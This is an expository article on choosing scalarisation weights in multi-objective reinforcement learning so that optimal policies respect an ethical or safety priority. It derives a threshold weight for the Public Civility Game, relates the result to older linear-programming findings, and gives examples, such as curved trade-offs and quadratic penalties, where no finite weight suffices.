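# Choosing scalarisation weights so that optimal policies respect a priority, and when such a weight exists

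## What does a weight do when one goal must come before another?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The designer who writes the rewards often has two goals. For example, a robot sent to a shop should bring back the right object and pay for it. The robot's job, fetching the object, is the *task objective*. The goal that must come first is the *priority objective*, which here is honesty and in other cases is safety or obeying the law.

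A common way to handle the pair is to multiply the priority reward by a weight, add the task reward, and train the agent on the sum. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that this is attractive because it turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, but that the sum may fail to capture the behaviour its designer intended. This is a particular concern when one goal has priority, because a large enough gain in one term of a sum makes up for any loss in the other, and no gain in the task should make up for a loss in the priority. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) train language models to solve mathematics problems correctly first and concisely only after that. They call fixed weighted sums "compensatory" because enough brevity can make up for a wrong answer.

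An agent that trades one goal against another may still choose exactly what an agent with a strict priority would choose, if the weight is right and no available option offers a large gain on the second goal for a small loss on the first. Whether such a weight exists is a mathematical question, and stating it precisely requires a few definitions.

### Markov decision processes and value vectors

The standard model of an agent that decides step by step is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a probability for each starting state, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action,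 not on how the agent got there.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is deterministic if it always gives the same action in the same state, and stochastic if the action is drawn from a probability distribution.

The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count: a reward k steps from now is worth γ^k times its face value. At γ = 0.7, a reward of 20 is worth 14 if it is one step away and 6.86 if it is three steps away. The smaller γ is, the more the agent favours immediate rewards (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The *value* of a policy is the sum of its discounted rewards, averaged over any randomness in the world and in the policy itself. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. With a single reward function, at least one deterministic policy is always optimal, as Roijers and colleagues note.

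Now suppose the agent receives two rewards at every step, R_0 for the task and R_e for the priority. Each policy then has two values, V_0 and V_e, which form its *value vector*. Unlike a single value, a value vector does not always determine which of two policies is better. A policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, which is the definition *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses for ethical trade-offs. When one policy is better on the task and the other is better on the priority, neither dominates, and choosing between them requires an additional rule.

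Because V_e is an average, a policy that commits a violation worth −10 in every second run has the same V_e, ignoring discounting, as one that commits a violation worth −5 in every run. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), where agents receive a task reward and a penalty of −10 for each ethical violation, warns that such averages cannot distinguish an objective that applies to each run from one that applies only in expectation.

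### The Public Civility Game

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) gives a small example in which two agents walk across a grid to their destinations. The left agent learns, while the other follows a fixed routine. Garbage blocks the learning agent's way. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or push it to a bin, which takes longer.

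The task reward is 20 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, so a faster trip is a better one. The priority reward comes from two events. Throwing the garbage at the other agent costs 10, and putting it in the bin earns 10. Three policies matter:

| Policy | What the agent does | V_0 | V_N (penalties) | V_E (praise) | V_e = V_N + V_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | throws the garbage away without regard to the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
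| Regimented | avoids hitting the other agent, but does not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethical | takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

(The capital and the small letter are easy to confuse. V_E is the praise alone, V_e the whole priority value.)

A reader can check these figures by hand with a discount factor of 0.7, which *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives for a later version of the game. Three steps at −1 followed by the 20 give −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 6.86 = 4.67. Four steps before the 20 give 2.27, and five give 0.59. Each increase in civility therefore delays the agent by one step. The praise for binning shrinks from 10 to 2.4 because it arrives four steps after the start, while the penalty for an immediate throw is not discounted.

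The 2022 paper uses two kinds of ethical reward for a reason taken from moral philosophy. Some actions, such as charity, are good without being obligatory, and a scheme with only "required", "forbidden" and "permitted" cannot represent them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore give a moral value two parts. The *normative* part consists of norms, and penalises the agent for doing what a norm forbids or omitting what a norm requires. The *evaluative* part measures how praiseworthy an action is, and rewards praiseworthy ones. Actions that are blameworthy but still permitted receive neither reward nor penalty. In the game, the norm forbids hitting the other agent, and using the bin is praiseworthy. The Regimented policy is so named because it follows the norm and does no more. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the same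 split to a simulated moral dilemma, with one reward for pushing and another for rescuing.

The 2021 paper also separates the two parts so that an agent does not accumulate praiseworthy deeds while disregarding its norms. Adding the parts into one V_e seems to bring that problem back, since ten units of praise cancel ten units of penalty. It does no harm here because the Ethical policy earns the most praise available and breaks no norm, so any policy that maximises the sum also maximises each part. If the most praiseworthy policy required a violation, maximising the sum would mean trading praise against penalties, and calling the result "ethical" would need further argument.

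The game is a toy example, useful because the whole problem fits in a table. In their systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found it in four papers, all by the same team, and observed that research groups in this field share very few test settings.

### The weight as an exchange rate

*Linear scalarisation* replaces several rewards with one weighted sum, here R_0 + w R_e, where w is the *priority weight*. Because averages and discounted sums add term by term, a policy's value under the new reward is V_0 + w V_e. An ordinary learning algorithm, given only the summed reward, looks for the policy that maximises this value.

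Suppose the agent compares two policies, and the second has more priority value but less task value. It prefers the second exactly when w times the gain in V_e exceeds the loss in V_0. So w is a price: the most task reward that the agent will give up for one unit of priority reward. Going from Unethical to Regimented costs 2.40 units of task value and gains 10 units of priority value, a price of 0.24 per unit. An agent with w = 0.1 finds this too dear. An agent with w = 0.5 takes the offer. The scalarised values of the three policies at a few weights are:

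| Weight w | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical | Optimal among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.67 | 2.27 | 0.83 | Unethical |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 2.27 | 1.79 | Regimented |
| 1 | −5.33 | 2.27 | 2.99 | Ethical |

The agent's learning procedure is the same in every row. At w = 0.1, the agent still hits people with garbage, even though it takes full account of the designer's penalty for doing so.

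Sometimes the weight is an actual market price. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport operator that weighs commuters' time against pollution and pays for pollution with credits bought on an open market. The weight is then the price of a credit, which changes from day to day. More often nobody has set the trade-off deliberately, and it has to be worked out from the rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for published reward functions for self-driving cars by finding the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward. If a completed trip earns 1, a crash earns −10 and staying parked earns 0, the break-even point is one crash in eleven trips, and driving is the better choice at any lower risk.

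The calculation was possible for nine reward functions, and seven of them ranked a trip that ends in a crash halfway above not leaving at all. Even the strictest of the nine would have accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where the comparison is unfair. Such low penalties can be defended on the grounds that a learner that crashes a lot at first may learn from a heavy penalty not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a competent policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. That seems right, and in any case the defence concerns how to train the car, not how to weigh crashes against trips.

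Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward functions. All eight had written a linear function and then adjusted its weights or terms until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory. *LPPG-RL* (2025) lists the need for domain knowledge and extensive tuning among the drawbacks of weighted sums.

Whether a weight is large or small depends on the units of the two rewards. The 2022 version of the civility game changed the ethical rewards from +10 and −10 to +1 and −1. The Ethical policy's V_e therefore drops from 2.4 to 0.24, though the agent behaves just as before, and a weight of 5 now penalises binning the garbage as much as a weight of 0.5 did. In general, if a designer multiplies the task reward by a and the priority reward by b, the weight has to change from w to w·a/b to keep the agent's choices the same. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact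 Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, point out that a reward on a much larger scale than the others can dominate the sum even when its weight is small.

Rescaling the rewards to a common range first is a partial remedy. Jang and colleagues describe a method for language models that normalises each reward separately before adding them up, and object that the result is still a weighted sum. They are right, because common units make the weights easier to interpret, but the weights still set a rate at which one goal is traded for another.

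### Two kinds of priority

"Must come first" can mean two things. One is a *lexicographic* priority, under which the agent maximises V_e and uses V_0 only to choose between policies that tie for the highest V_e, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) writes this as a constrained problem: optimise the second objective, subject to the solution being optimal for the first. A policy chosen this way is *lexicographically optimal*, or "ethical-optimal" in the machine ethics literature. In the civility game it is the Ethical policy, and it would still be if the detour to the bin took a thousand steps.

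A *limit constraint* is less demanding. It requires V_e to reach a set level, and the agent is free to maximise V_0 among the policies that do. Roijers and colleagues note that this too is an explicit priority, because any policy that misses the limit ranks below every policy that meets it, however well it does the task. If the limit in the civility game is V_e ≥ 0, the Unethical policy fails, and Regimented is the better of the two that pass, since the extra praise for using the bin no longer affects the ranking.

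A lexicographic priority and a limit can produce different behaviour. If a car's priority objective is to have as few collisions as possible, and every way of driving carries some risk, the optimal policy under a lexicographic priority is to stay in the garage forever. Most people instead want a car to keep collisions below some acceptable rate and, within that limit, to make the trip quickly. A lexicographic priority suits goals that the agent can fully achieve while still doing its task, such as not stealing.

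A lexicographic priority is also hard to reconcile with the usual theory of rational choice. The test that Knox and colleagues apply relies on the continuity axiom of utility theory, by which an agent that ranks three outcomes must be indifferent between the middle one and some gamble on the other two. A lexicographic agent can violate this axiom, because no chance of a faster trip compensates it for even a slight increase in expected harm. A weighted sum always satisfies the axiom. The two are therefore different kinds of preference, and at best they select the same policies in a particular environment.

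### The achievable set

We can see what such agreement would involve by plotting every policy's value vector as a point, with V_0 on the horizontal axis and V_e on the vertical axis. The points fill a region called the *achievable set*. In the civility game, the Ethical policy is at the top, at (0.59, 2.4), Regimented is lower and to the right, at (2.27, 0), and Unethical is far down on the right, at (4.67, −10). Policies that reach the goal slowly, or never reach it, fill in the region to the left.

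The achievable set is convex because an agent can choose between policies at random. If it tosses a coin at the start and follows the Ethical policy on heads and the Unethical one on tails, it gets the point halfway between them, (2.63, −3.8). Other odds give the other points on the connecting line. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, discounting, and a nonzero chance of starting in every state, Li and colleagues prove that the set is a closed convex polytope and that deterministic policies attain all its corners. With two objectives, the polytope is a polygon, including its edges. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the set has the same kind of shape when the objectives are average costs per step instead of discounted sums.

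In the drawing, the weight w sets the slope of a line. All points with the same V_0 + w V_e lie on a straight line that moves w units to the left for each unit it rises. The optimal policies are where this line last touches the polygon as it slides outwards, up and to the right. At w = 0 the line is vertical and last touches the corner furthest to the right, the Unethical policy. As w grows, the line tilts towards the horizontal and the point of contact moves up the edge of the polygon to Regimented and then to Ethical. Boyd and Lall, in *Multi-objective least-squares*, draw the same picture for two costs to be minimised, so their line moves down towards the origin. Their boundary is a curve, so the best point slides along it as the weight changes, whereas on a polygon the best point stays at one corner over a range of weights and then jumps to the next.

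At the weight where the optimum jumps from one corner to another, the line lies along the edge between them. Both corners and every mixture of them are then optimal, and a learning algorithm may return any of these. Every optimal policy of the weighted sum must therefore respect the priority, not just some of them.

In the drawing, the lexicographic rule corresponds to pushing a horizontal line up until it touches the top of the set, then moving right as far as the set extends at that height. No weight makes the line exactly horizontal. Every finite w leaves some tilt, so the agent would still give up some of the priority objective for a large enough gain in the other. The designer needs a tilt slight enough that the line touches the achievable set only at the lexicographic point. If this holds for all weights above some value, that value is called the *threshold weight*, w*. Constructing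 a single-reward environment with a sufficient weight is called *ethical embedding*. In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues posed the problem of finding, for two given objectives, a positive weight for which all optimal policies of the weighted sum are ethical-optimal.

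## When does a weight exist that makes every optimal policy respect the priority?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who posed the problem, proved in 2021 that a sufficient weight exists if the MDP has finitely many states and actions and at least one policy fulfils the ethical objective completely. With a little more work, their short argument also gives an exact formula for the threshold weight w*. Their result is a special case of one that operations researchers already knew in the early 1980s.

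### The theorem and its condition

In the theorem, a policy is *ethical* if it maximises both the normative value V_N and the evaluative value V_E. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also has the highest task value V_0 among ethical policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that at least one ethical policy exists, a condition they compare to the maxim "ought implies can". Under this assumption, some finite weight w > 0 makes every optimal policy of the summed reward R_0 + w(R_N + R_E) ethical-optimal.

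A large enough weight makes every optimal policy maximise V_e even without the theorem's condition that an ethical policy exists. If one does exist, the ethical policies are exactly the ones that maximise V_e, as in the civility game, and "ethical-optimal" means the same as "lexicographically optimal". If none exists, a policy that maximises V_e may trade penalties against praise.

The 2021 paper sketches the proof in two steps. First, suppose an unethical deterministic policy is optimal at some weight. It has less V_e than an ethical policy, so raising the weight lowers its scalarised value relative to the ethical policy's, and above some threshold weight it is no longer optimal. Second, a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so a weight above the largest of these thresholds rules out every unethical one. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so at that weight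 there is still an optimal deterministic policy, and any such policy must be ethical.

The sketch leaves a small gap by going straight from "ethical" to "ethical-optimal", since an ethical policy might still do its task badly. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar fill this gap in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the same work. All ethical policies have the same V_e, so the weighted term adds the same amount to each of their scores, and only those with the highest V_0 can be optimal.

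### A full proof, with a formula for w*

This argument shows that a weight exists but does not give its value, and it covers only deterministic policies. Both omissions are easy to fix.

A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so an MDP with ten states and four actions has 4^10 = 1,048,576 of them. There are infinitely many stochastic policies, but each of their value vectors is a weighted average of the value vectors of deterministic policies. If a stochastic policy had a value vector outside the polygon that the deterministic policies span, a straight line would separate that point from the polygon. Then, for some numbers a and b, the policy would have a higher a V_0 + b V_e than every deterministic policy. This is impossible, because a V_0 + b V_e is the policy's value under the single reward a R_0 + b R_e, and some deterministic policy is always optimal under a single reward.

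Let M be the highest V_e of any policy, and let U be the highest V_0 among policies with V_e = M. The lexicographically optimal policies are those with the value vector (U, M), and their weighted-sum score is U + wM. At least one of them is deterministic. No deterministic policy has V_e above M, so a stochastic policy with V_e = M must be an average of deterministic policies that all have V_e = M, and its V_0 cannot exceed the highest V_0 among them.

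Let p be any deterministic policy. If V_e(p) = M, its score is U − V_0(p) below U + wM for every weight w, so p is optimal only if V_0(p) = U.

If V_e(p) < M, define the ratio

r(p) = [V_0(p) − U] / [M − V_e(p)].

The numerator is the task value that p gains by falling short of the priority, and the denominator is the priority value that it gives up. The lexicographically optimal policies lead p by

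(U + wM) − (V_0(p) + w V_e(p)) = [M − V_e(p)] · [w − r(p)].

The first bracket is positive, so p scores below U + wM exactly when w > r(p). Let w* be the largest of these ratios, which exists because there are finitely many deterministic policies, or zero if none is positive. When w > w*, every deterministic policy with V_e below M scores less than U + wM, and the only optimal deterministic policies are those with the value vector (U, M).

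A stochastic policy's value vector is an average of deterministic policies' value vectors, so its score is the same average of their scores. It can therefore reach the top score only if every deterministic policy in the average does. When w > w*, those deterministic policies all have the value vector (U, M), so the stochastic policy has it too. This proves that for every w > w*, every optimal policy of the weighted sum, stochastic or deterministic, is lexicographically optimal.

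The formula also shows that no smaller threshold works. Suppose w* is positive, and let q be a policy with the largest ratio. At any weight below w*, q scores higher than the lexicographically optimal policies, so none of them is optimal. At w*, they tie with q for the top score, and any mixture of q with one of them is also optimal. If no ratio is positive, w* is zero and any positive weight works. This happens when no policy can do the task better by neglecting the priority, as with a robot whose quickest route is also its safest.

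The values in this proof are averages over the possible starting states. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want a policy that is ethical-optimal from every state, which is a slightly stronger requirement. The proof covers this case too, because each starting state has its own threshold and there are finitely many states, so a weight above the largest threshold is sufficient for all of them.

Letting the agent randomise gains nothing for a lexicographic priority when the payoffs have a finite average under every strategy, as discounted rewards in a finite MDP do. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) proves that, for such payoffs, if a lexicographically optimal strategy exists, so does a deterministic one. For some more unusual payoffs, the best strategy may have to randomise. The threshold argument does not depend on discounting, because deterministic policies also form the corners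 in the average-cost setting of *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*.

### The threshold in the civility game

In the Public Civility Game, the Ethical policy has the value vector (0.59, 2.4), so U = 0.59 and M = 2.4. The other two policies have these ratios:

| Policy | Task value gained, V_0 − U | Priority value given up, M − V_e | Ratio |
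|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 − 0.59 = 4.08 | 2.4 + 10 = 12.4 | 0.33 |
| Regimented | 2.27 − 0.59 = 1.68 | 2.4 − 0 = 2.4 | 0.70 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found that only these three policies are worth considering at any positive weight. No other policy therefore has a larger ratio, so w* = 0.70.

The Regimented policy sets the threshold, although the Unethical policy leads to much worse behaviour. Under the Unethical policy, the agent throws garbage at someone, which saves two steps but loses 12.4 units of priority value, so even a modest weight rules it out. Under the Regimented policy, the agent walks past the bin, which saves one step and loses only 2.4 units, so ruling it out takes a larger weight. In general, the last policy to be ruled out is the one that gains the most task value per unit of priority value lost, and this may well be a policy that falls only slightly short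 of the priority.

Near the threshold, the scores are as follows:

| Weight w | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | −2.23 | 2.270 | 2.246 | Regimented |
| 0.70 | −2.33 | 2.270 | 2.270 | Regimented, Ethical and all their mixtures |
| 0.71 | −2.43 | 2.270 | 2.294 | Ethical |

The tie at 0.70 is exact. The two policies earn the same task rewards until the fourth step after the start, when the Regimented agent receives its 20 and the Ethical agent receives −1. The Ethical agent receives its 20 one step later, which at a discount factor of 0.7 is worth 14 at the fourth step. The delay therefore reduces its task return, valued at the fourth step, by 21 − 14 = 7 units. At that same step it puts the garbage in the bin and earns 10 units of praise, so the two policies tie when the weight on praise is 7/10 = 0.70.

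A weight of exactly 0.70 is therefore not enough, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used 0.71. They trained the agent on the summed reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, and the agent learned to take the garbage to the bin. In the workshop version, the agent's values settled at 0.59 and 2.4 in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

The workshop version uses a slightly different game, in which the other agent has a 50% chance of standing still on its first step. The Unethical policy now has V_e = −5, and the Regimented policy has the value vector (1.43, 1.2). Their ratios are 0.55 and 0.70, so the threshold is the same. It doesn't change because (1.43, 1.2) is the midpoint of the polygon edge between the old Regimented policy at (2.27, 0) and the Ethical policy at (0.59, 2.4), and every point on that edge except the Ethical corner has the same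 ratio.

The 2021 paper states the problem with separate weights for penalties and praise, w_N and w_E, and then proves that a single shared weight is enough. The weights can also differ. An ethical policy is at least as good as any other on both penalties and praise, so any pair of weights works if both exceed w*, and sometimes one can be smaller. The Regimented policy breaks no norm, so only praise can make it score below an ethical policy, which requires w_E > 0.70. With w_E = 0.71, a penalty weight just above 0.24 is enough to also rule out the Unethical policy.

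Even if large weights are safe, the task reward is still needed to decide between policies that tie on the priority, and any finite weight, however large, keeps it in the sum. If the designer trained the agent on the priority reward alone, every policy that takes the garbage to the bin without delay would be optimal, including one that bins the garbage and then wanders the grid forever. This Wanderer has the same V_e as the Ethical policy, 2.4, but its V_0 is −1/(1 − 0.7) = −3.33.

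### The same result in linear programming

*Linear programming* means choosing numbers that minimise or maximise a linear function while satisfying linear equations and inequalities. Sherali, in *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982), and Sherali and Soyster, in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983), studied how a weighted sum can replace a strict ranking of several such functions. Operations researchers use "preemptive" to mean lexicographic. Sugishita and Carvalho, in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025), trace to these papers the now well-known fact that if we multiply the first of two costs by a large enough number N and add the second, the solutions that minimise the sum are exactly the lexicographically optimal ones.

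An MDP is a linear programme in disguise. For each state s and action a, let x(s, a) be the average number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, where an occasion k steps from the start counts as γ^k. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use these discounted counts to write the value of a policy as a linear function: multiply each count by the reward for that state and action, and add up the results. The counts must also satisfy one linear equation per state, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere else:

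total count of s = probability of starting in s + γ · (average discounted number of moves into s).

Conversely, any nonnegative counts that satisfy these equations belong to some policy, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a point in a many-sided solid with finitely many corners. V_0 and V_e project this solid onto a plane, where its image is the polygon of the previous section. In both settings, the lexicographic optimum is a corner of the polygon, the edge leading down from it towards higher task value has a definite slope, and w* is the weight at which the line of equal scores lies along that edge. The 2021 theorem is therefore a special case of the older result, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not cite.

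The translation also settles what happens if the starting state changes. In the equations above, the starting probabilities are the constants on the right-hand side, and Sugishita and Carvalho point out that the weights in the earlier papers depend on these constants. They prove a bound that does not. If all the coefficients are whole numbers, the weight suffices for every right-hand side as soon as

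N ≥ 3 · Δ(A) · max ‖c_j‖₁,

where A is the table of coefficients in the constraints, Δ(A) is the largest absolute determinant of any square block of A, and ‖c_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients of the j-th objective. Applied to an MDP with rational data, rescaled to whole numbers, this yields a single weight that works for every starting distribution.

Their proof uses directions of improvement instead of policies. If a point is not optimal, it can be improved by moving in some direction whose coordinates are whole numbers no larger than Δ(A). Moving one full length in such a direction changes the first objective by a whole number, so any nonzero change is at least 1. The same move changes the second objective by at most N/3. Multiplying the first objective by N therefore makes its smallest nonzero change outweigh the largest possible change in the second. As in the proof above,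 the argument depends on finiteness. There are only finitely many directions to check, so the exchange rate between the objectives is bounded.

Researchers routinely use this technique. The MaRDI portal, a mathematical database, lists forty works related to Sherali's paper, on problems such as planning bus evacuations and assigning judges to competitions. A recent example is *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026), which maximises M times the first objective minus the second. The paper computes a value for M and then adds 1 to make the order strict, for the same reason that the civility game needs 0.71 rather than 0.70.

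### Some optimal policies, all optimal policies, or the whole ranking

A designer who wants a weighted sum to "respect the priority" might mean any of three things:

- Some optimal policy of the sum is lexicographically optimal.
- Every optimal policy of the sum is lexicographically optimal.
- The sum ranks all policies, good and bad, in the same order as the priority does.

In the civility game, any weight of at least 0.70 achieves the weakest of these. Any weight above 0.70 also makes every optimal policy lexicographically optimal, but no weight reproduces the whole ranking.

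*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that in an MDP with several rewards, every policy that no other policy Pareto-dominates is optimal for some set of positive weights. A lexicographically optimal policy is undominated, so for some weights an optimal policy respects the priority. But the result does not guarantee that an undominated policy is ever the only optimal one. For example, a policy that tosses a coin between Regimented and Ethical is also undominated, and it is optimal only at a weight of 0.70, where it ties with both of those policies.

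The lexicographic optimum is a corner of the achievable set, meaning that it is not a mixture of two other achievable points. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves this without assuming anything about the set's shape. Suppose the optimum were such a mixture. Neither point can have more of the first objective than the optimum has, and their weighted average has exactly as much, so both have the same amount. The same reasoning applies to the second objective, so both points are the optimum itself, which contradicts the assumption that they differ from it.

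With two objectives, Bachtler's results also imply that the intervals of weights for neighbouring corners share only an endpoint. In the civility game the intervals are 0 to 0.24 for Unethical, 0.24 to 0.70 for Regimented, and 0.70 upwards for Ethical. The lexicographic corner always has the last interval, the one without an upper end. Moving from "some" to "every" therefore costs the designer almost nothing, since any increase above w* breaks the tie. (If the achievable set has a curved edge, there may be no such interval, which is one of the ways the theorem can fail.)

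Skalse and Abate ask when a single *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, can reproduce the whole ranking of policies given by a rule for combining several rewards, rather than only its optimal policies. They prove that if any Markov reward can do this, a weighted sum of the original rewards can. They also prove that no Markov reward can do it for the lexicographic rule with two rewards, except in the degenerate cases where one reward gives every policy the same value, or where the two rewards rank all policies identically or in exactly opposite orders.

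Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose a single reward R reproduced the lexicographic order. Then R would never rank two policies in the opposite order to R_e. By an earlier theorem of Skalse and others, two non-trivial rewards that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders must rank all policies identically. So R would have to rank any two policies with the same V_e equally. But the lexicographic order does not, because it ranks policies with the same V_e by V_0.

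The Wanderer has the value vector (−3.33, 2.4). An agent that follows the Ethical policy 99 times in 100 and the Regimented policy once has (0.61, 2.376). The priority order ranks the Wanderer higher because its V_e is higher, but at a weight of 100 the Wanderer scores 236.7 and the mixture scores 238.2. A weight of 200 ranks this pair correctly, but it ranks the Wanderer too low against an agent that follows the Regimented policy only once in 1,000 times. For any weight, an agent can follow the Regimented policy rarely enough that the difference in V_0 outweighs the weighted difference in V_e.

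A more complicated formula would not help either. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, recall the well-known fact that no function can map the points of a square to single numbers in a way that preserves their lexicographic order. Each level of V_e contains policies with different values of V_0, so the function would have to give each level its own interval of the number line, running from its worst policy to its best, and the intervals for different levels could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a fraction that no other interval contains, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels and only countably many fractions.

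This does not contradict the theorem of 2021, which concerns only the top of the ranking. In the example above, the Ethical policy scores 240.6 at a weight of 100 and comes first under both rules, which differ only in which of two worse policies they place second. Skalse and Abate draw the same distinction. They note that the problem is "rather trivial" if the aim is only to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, since it is enough to give a reward of 0 for the action that the policy would take and −1 for any other. But a designer can write such a reward only after working out what the agent should do in every state, whereas ethical embedding starts from the two rewards and needs only one additional number.

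Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the optimal ones, because in a complex environment such as robotics an algorithm will usually find only an imperfect policy. This is a serious objection to relying on the theorem alone. It is less clear that the correct ranking is the lexicographic one. The Wanderer bins the garbage but never reaches its goal, and a designer may well prefer an agent that reaches its goal but is very slightly less reliable at binning the garbage.

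The impossibility also depends on including stochastic policies. Deterministic policies form finitely many pairs, each with its own exchange rate, so a weight above the largest rate ranks every pair according to the priority. This weight may have to be well above w*. For instance, ranking the Wanderer above the Regimented policy requires a weight above (2.27 + 3.33)/2.4 = 2.33, over three times the 0.70 that is enough to put the Ethical policy first.

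## In which problems does no weight exist?

The finite theorem works because, among finitely many deterministic policies, some policy has the largest ratio r(p) of task value gained to priority value given up. With infinitely many policies, the ratios may be unbounded. For every finite weight, some policy then has a larger ratio and outscores the lexicographic optimum. If the ratios are bounded, the earlier inequality shows that any weight above the bound is enough, even with infinitely many policies.

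A weight can also fail to exist in a finite problem. This happens if training adds a non-reward term to the score, or if the priority objective has parts that no single policy can maximise together.

### A rounded edge

A robot near a cliff takes a single one-metre step in any direction between north and east. Its task reward is the distance it moves east, towards its goal, and its priority reward is the distance it moves north, away from the cliff. A step at angle t from north has value vector (V_0, V_e) = (sin t, cos t). The lexicographic optimum is a step due north, with value vector (0, 1).

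An agent trained on the weighted sum maximises sin t + w cos t. The derivative, cos t − w sin t, is zero when tan t = 1/w, so the agent always turns a little towards the east:

| Weight w | Angle from north | Task value V_0 | Shortfall in V_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.57° | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

The shortfall is roughly 1/(2w²), which is positive for every finite w. The ratio for a step at angle t is sin t/(1 − cos t), or cot(t/2). It is about 11 at ten degrees and 115 at one degree, and it grows without limit as t approaches zero. In the drawing of the achievable set, a smooth arc replaces the polygon's corner. The arc is horizontal at its highest point, so only a horizontal line is tangent to it there, and no finite weight produces a horizontal line.

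*Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* (Geoffrion, 1967) gives the general condition. An undominated option is *properly efficient* if there is a number K such that any other option that gains on one objective loses on some other objective, and the gain is at most K times that loss. Geoffrion proves that any option maximising a weighted sum with positive weights is properly efficient. With two objectives and weights 1 and w, the bound holds with K equal to the larger of w and 1/w. A lexicographic optimum that is not properly efficient therefore cannot be optimal at any finite weight.

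The converse theorem, that every properly efficient option maximises some weighted sum, requires concave objectives on a convex set. A lexicographic optimum does not need this assumption. No policy has a higher V_e, so another policy can improve only on the task. K is therefore an upper bound on r(p), and any weight above K works. For a priority that the agent should maximise, a sufficient weight exists exactly when the lexicographic optimum is properly efficient.

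Geoffrion introduced the definition to exclude improper points, which he considered anomalous. A person who still wants more of one objective has little reason to refuse a gain that is arbitrarily large compared with the loss. By turning one degree, the robot gets 1.7 centimetres closer to its goal and gives up 0.15 millimetres of distance from the cliff. A strict priority requires the robot to refuse this trade. A designer who would accept it does not have a lexicographic priority, and the weighted sum gives that designer the better answer.

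Kuhn and Tucker had already proposed a definition in 1950 that excludes points where a first-order gain in one objective causes only a second-order loss in another. The robot's step is an example, because for small t the gain is about t and the loss about t²/2. Geoffrion found a case that their definition misses, with objectives x² and −x³ for x ≥ 0. At x = 0 both slopes are zero, so comparing slopes does not exclude the point, but the ratio of gain to loss in moving from 0 to x is 1/x, which has no upper limit as x approaches 0.

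Some problems have no properly efficient solution, and *Proper efficiency, scalarization and transformation in multi-objective optimization* (2019) gives an example. In such a problem, no weighted sum with positive weights has an optimum.

### The shape of the penalty

When actions are continuous, whether an exact weight exists can depend on how the penalty is defined. Suppose a delivery robot earns one unit of task reward for each metre it advances, and its priority is not to cross a line on the floor. If the penalty is d when the robot stops d metres past the line, and the penalty has weight w, each metre past the line adds 1 to the robot's total and subtracts w, so at any weight above 1 the robot stops exactly at the line. If the penalty is d² instead, the robot maximises d − wd² and stops 1/(2w) metres past the line, so no finite weight is exact. The robot overshoots by 5 centimetres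 at a weight of 10 and by 5 millimetres at a weight of 100.

Both penalties are zero for exactly the same positions, so they have the same lexicographic optimum. Whether a weight exists therefore depends on how the designer scores small violations, as well as on what counts as a violation.

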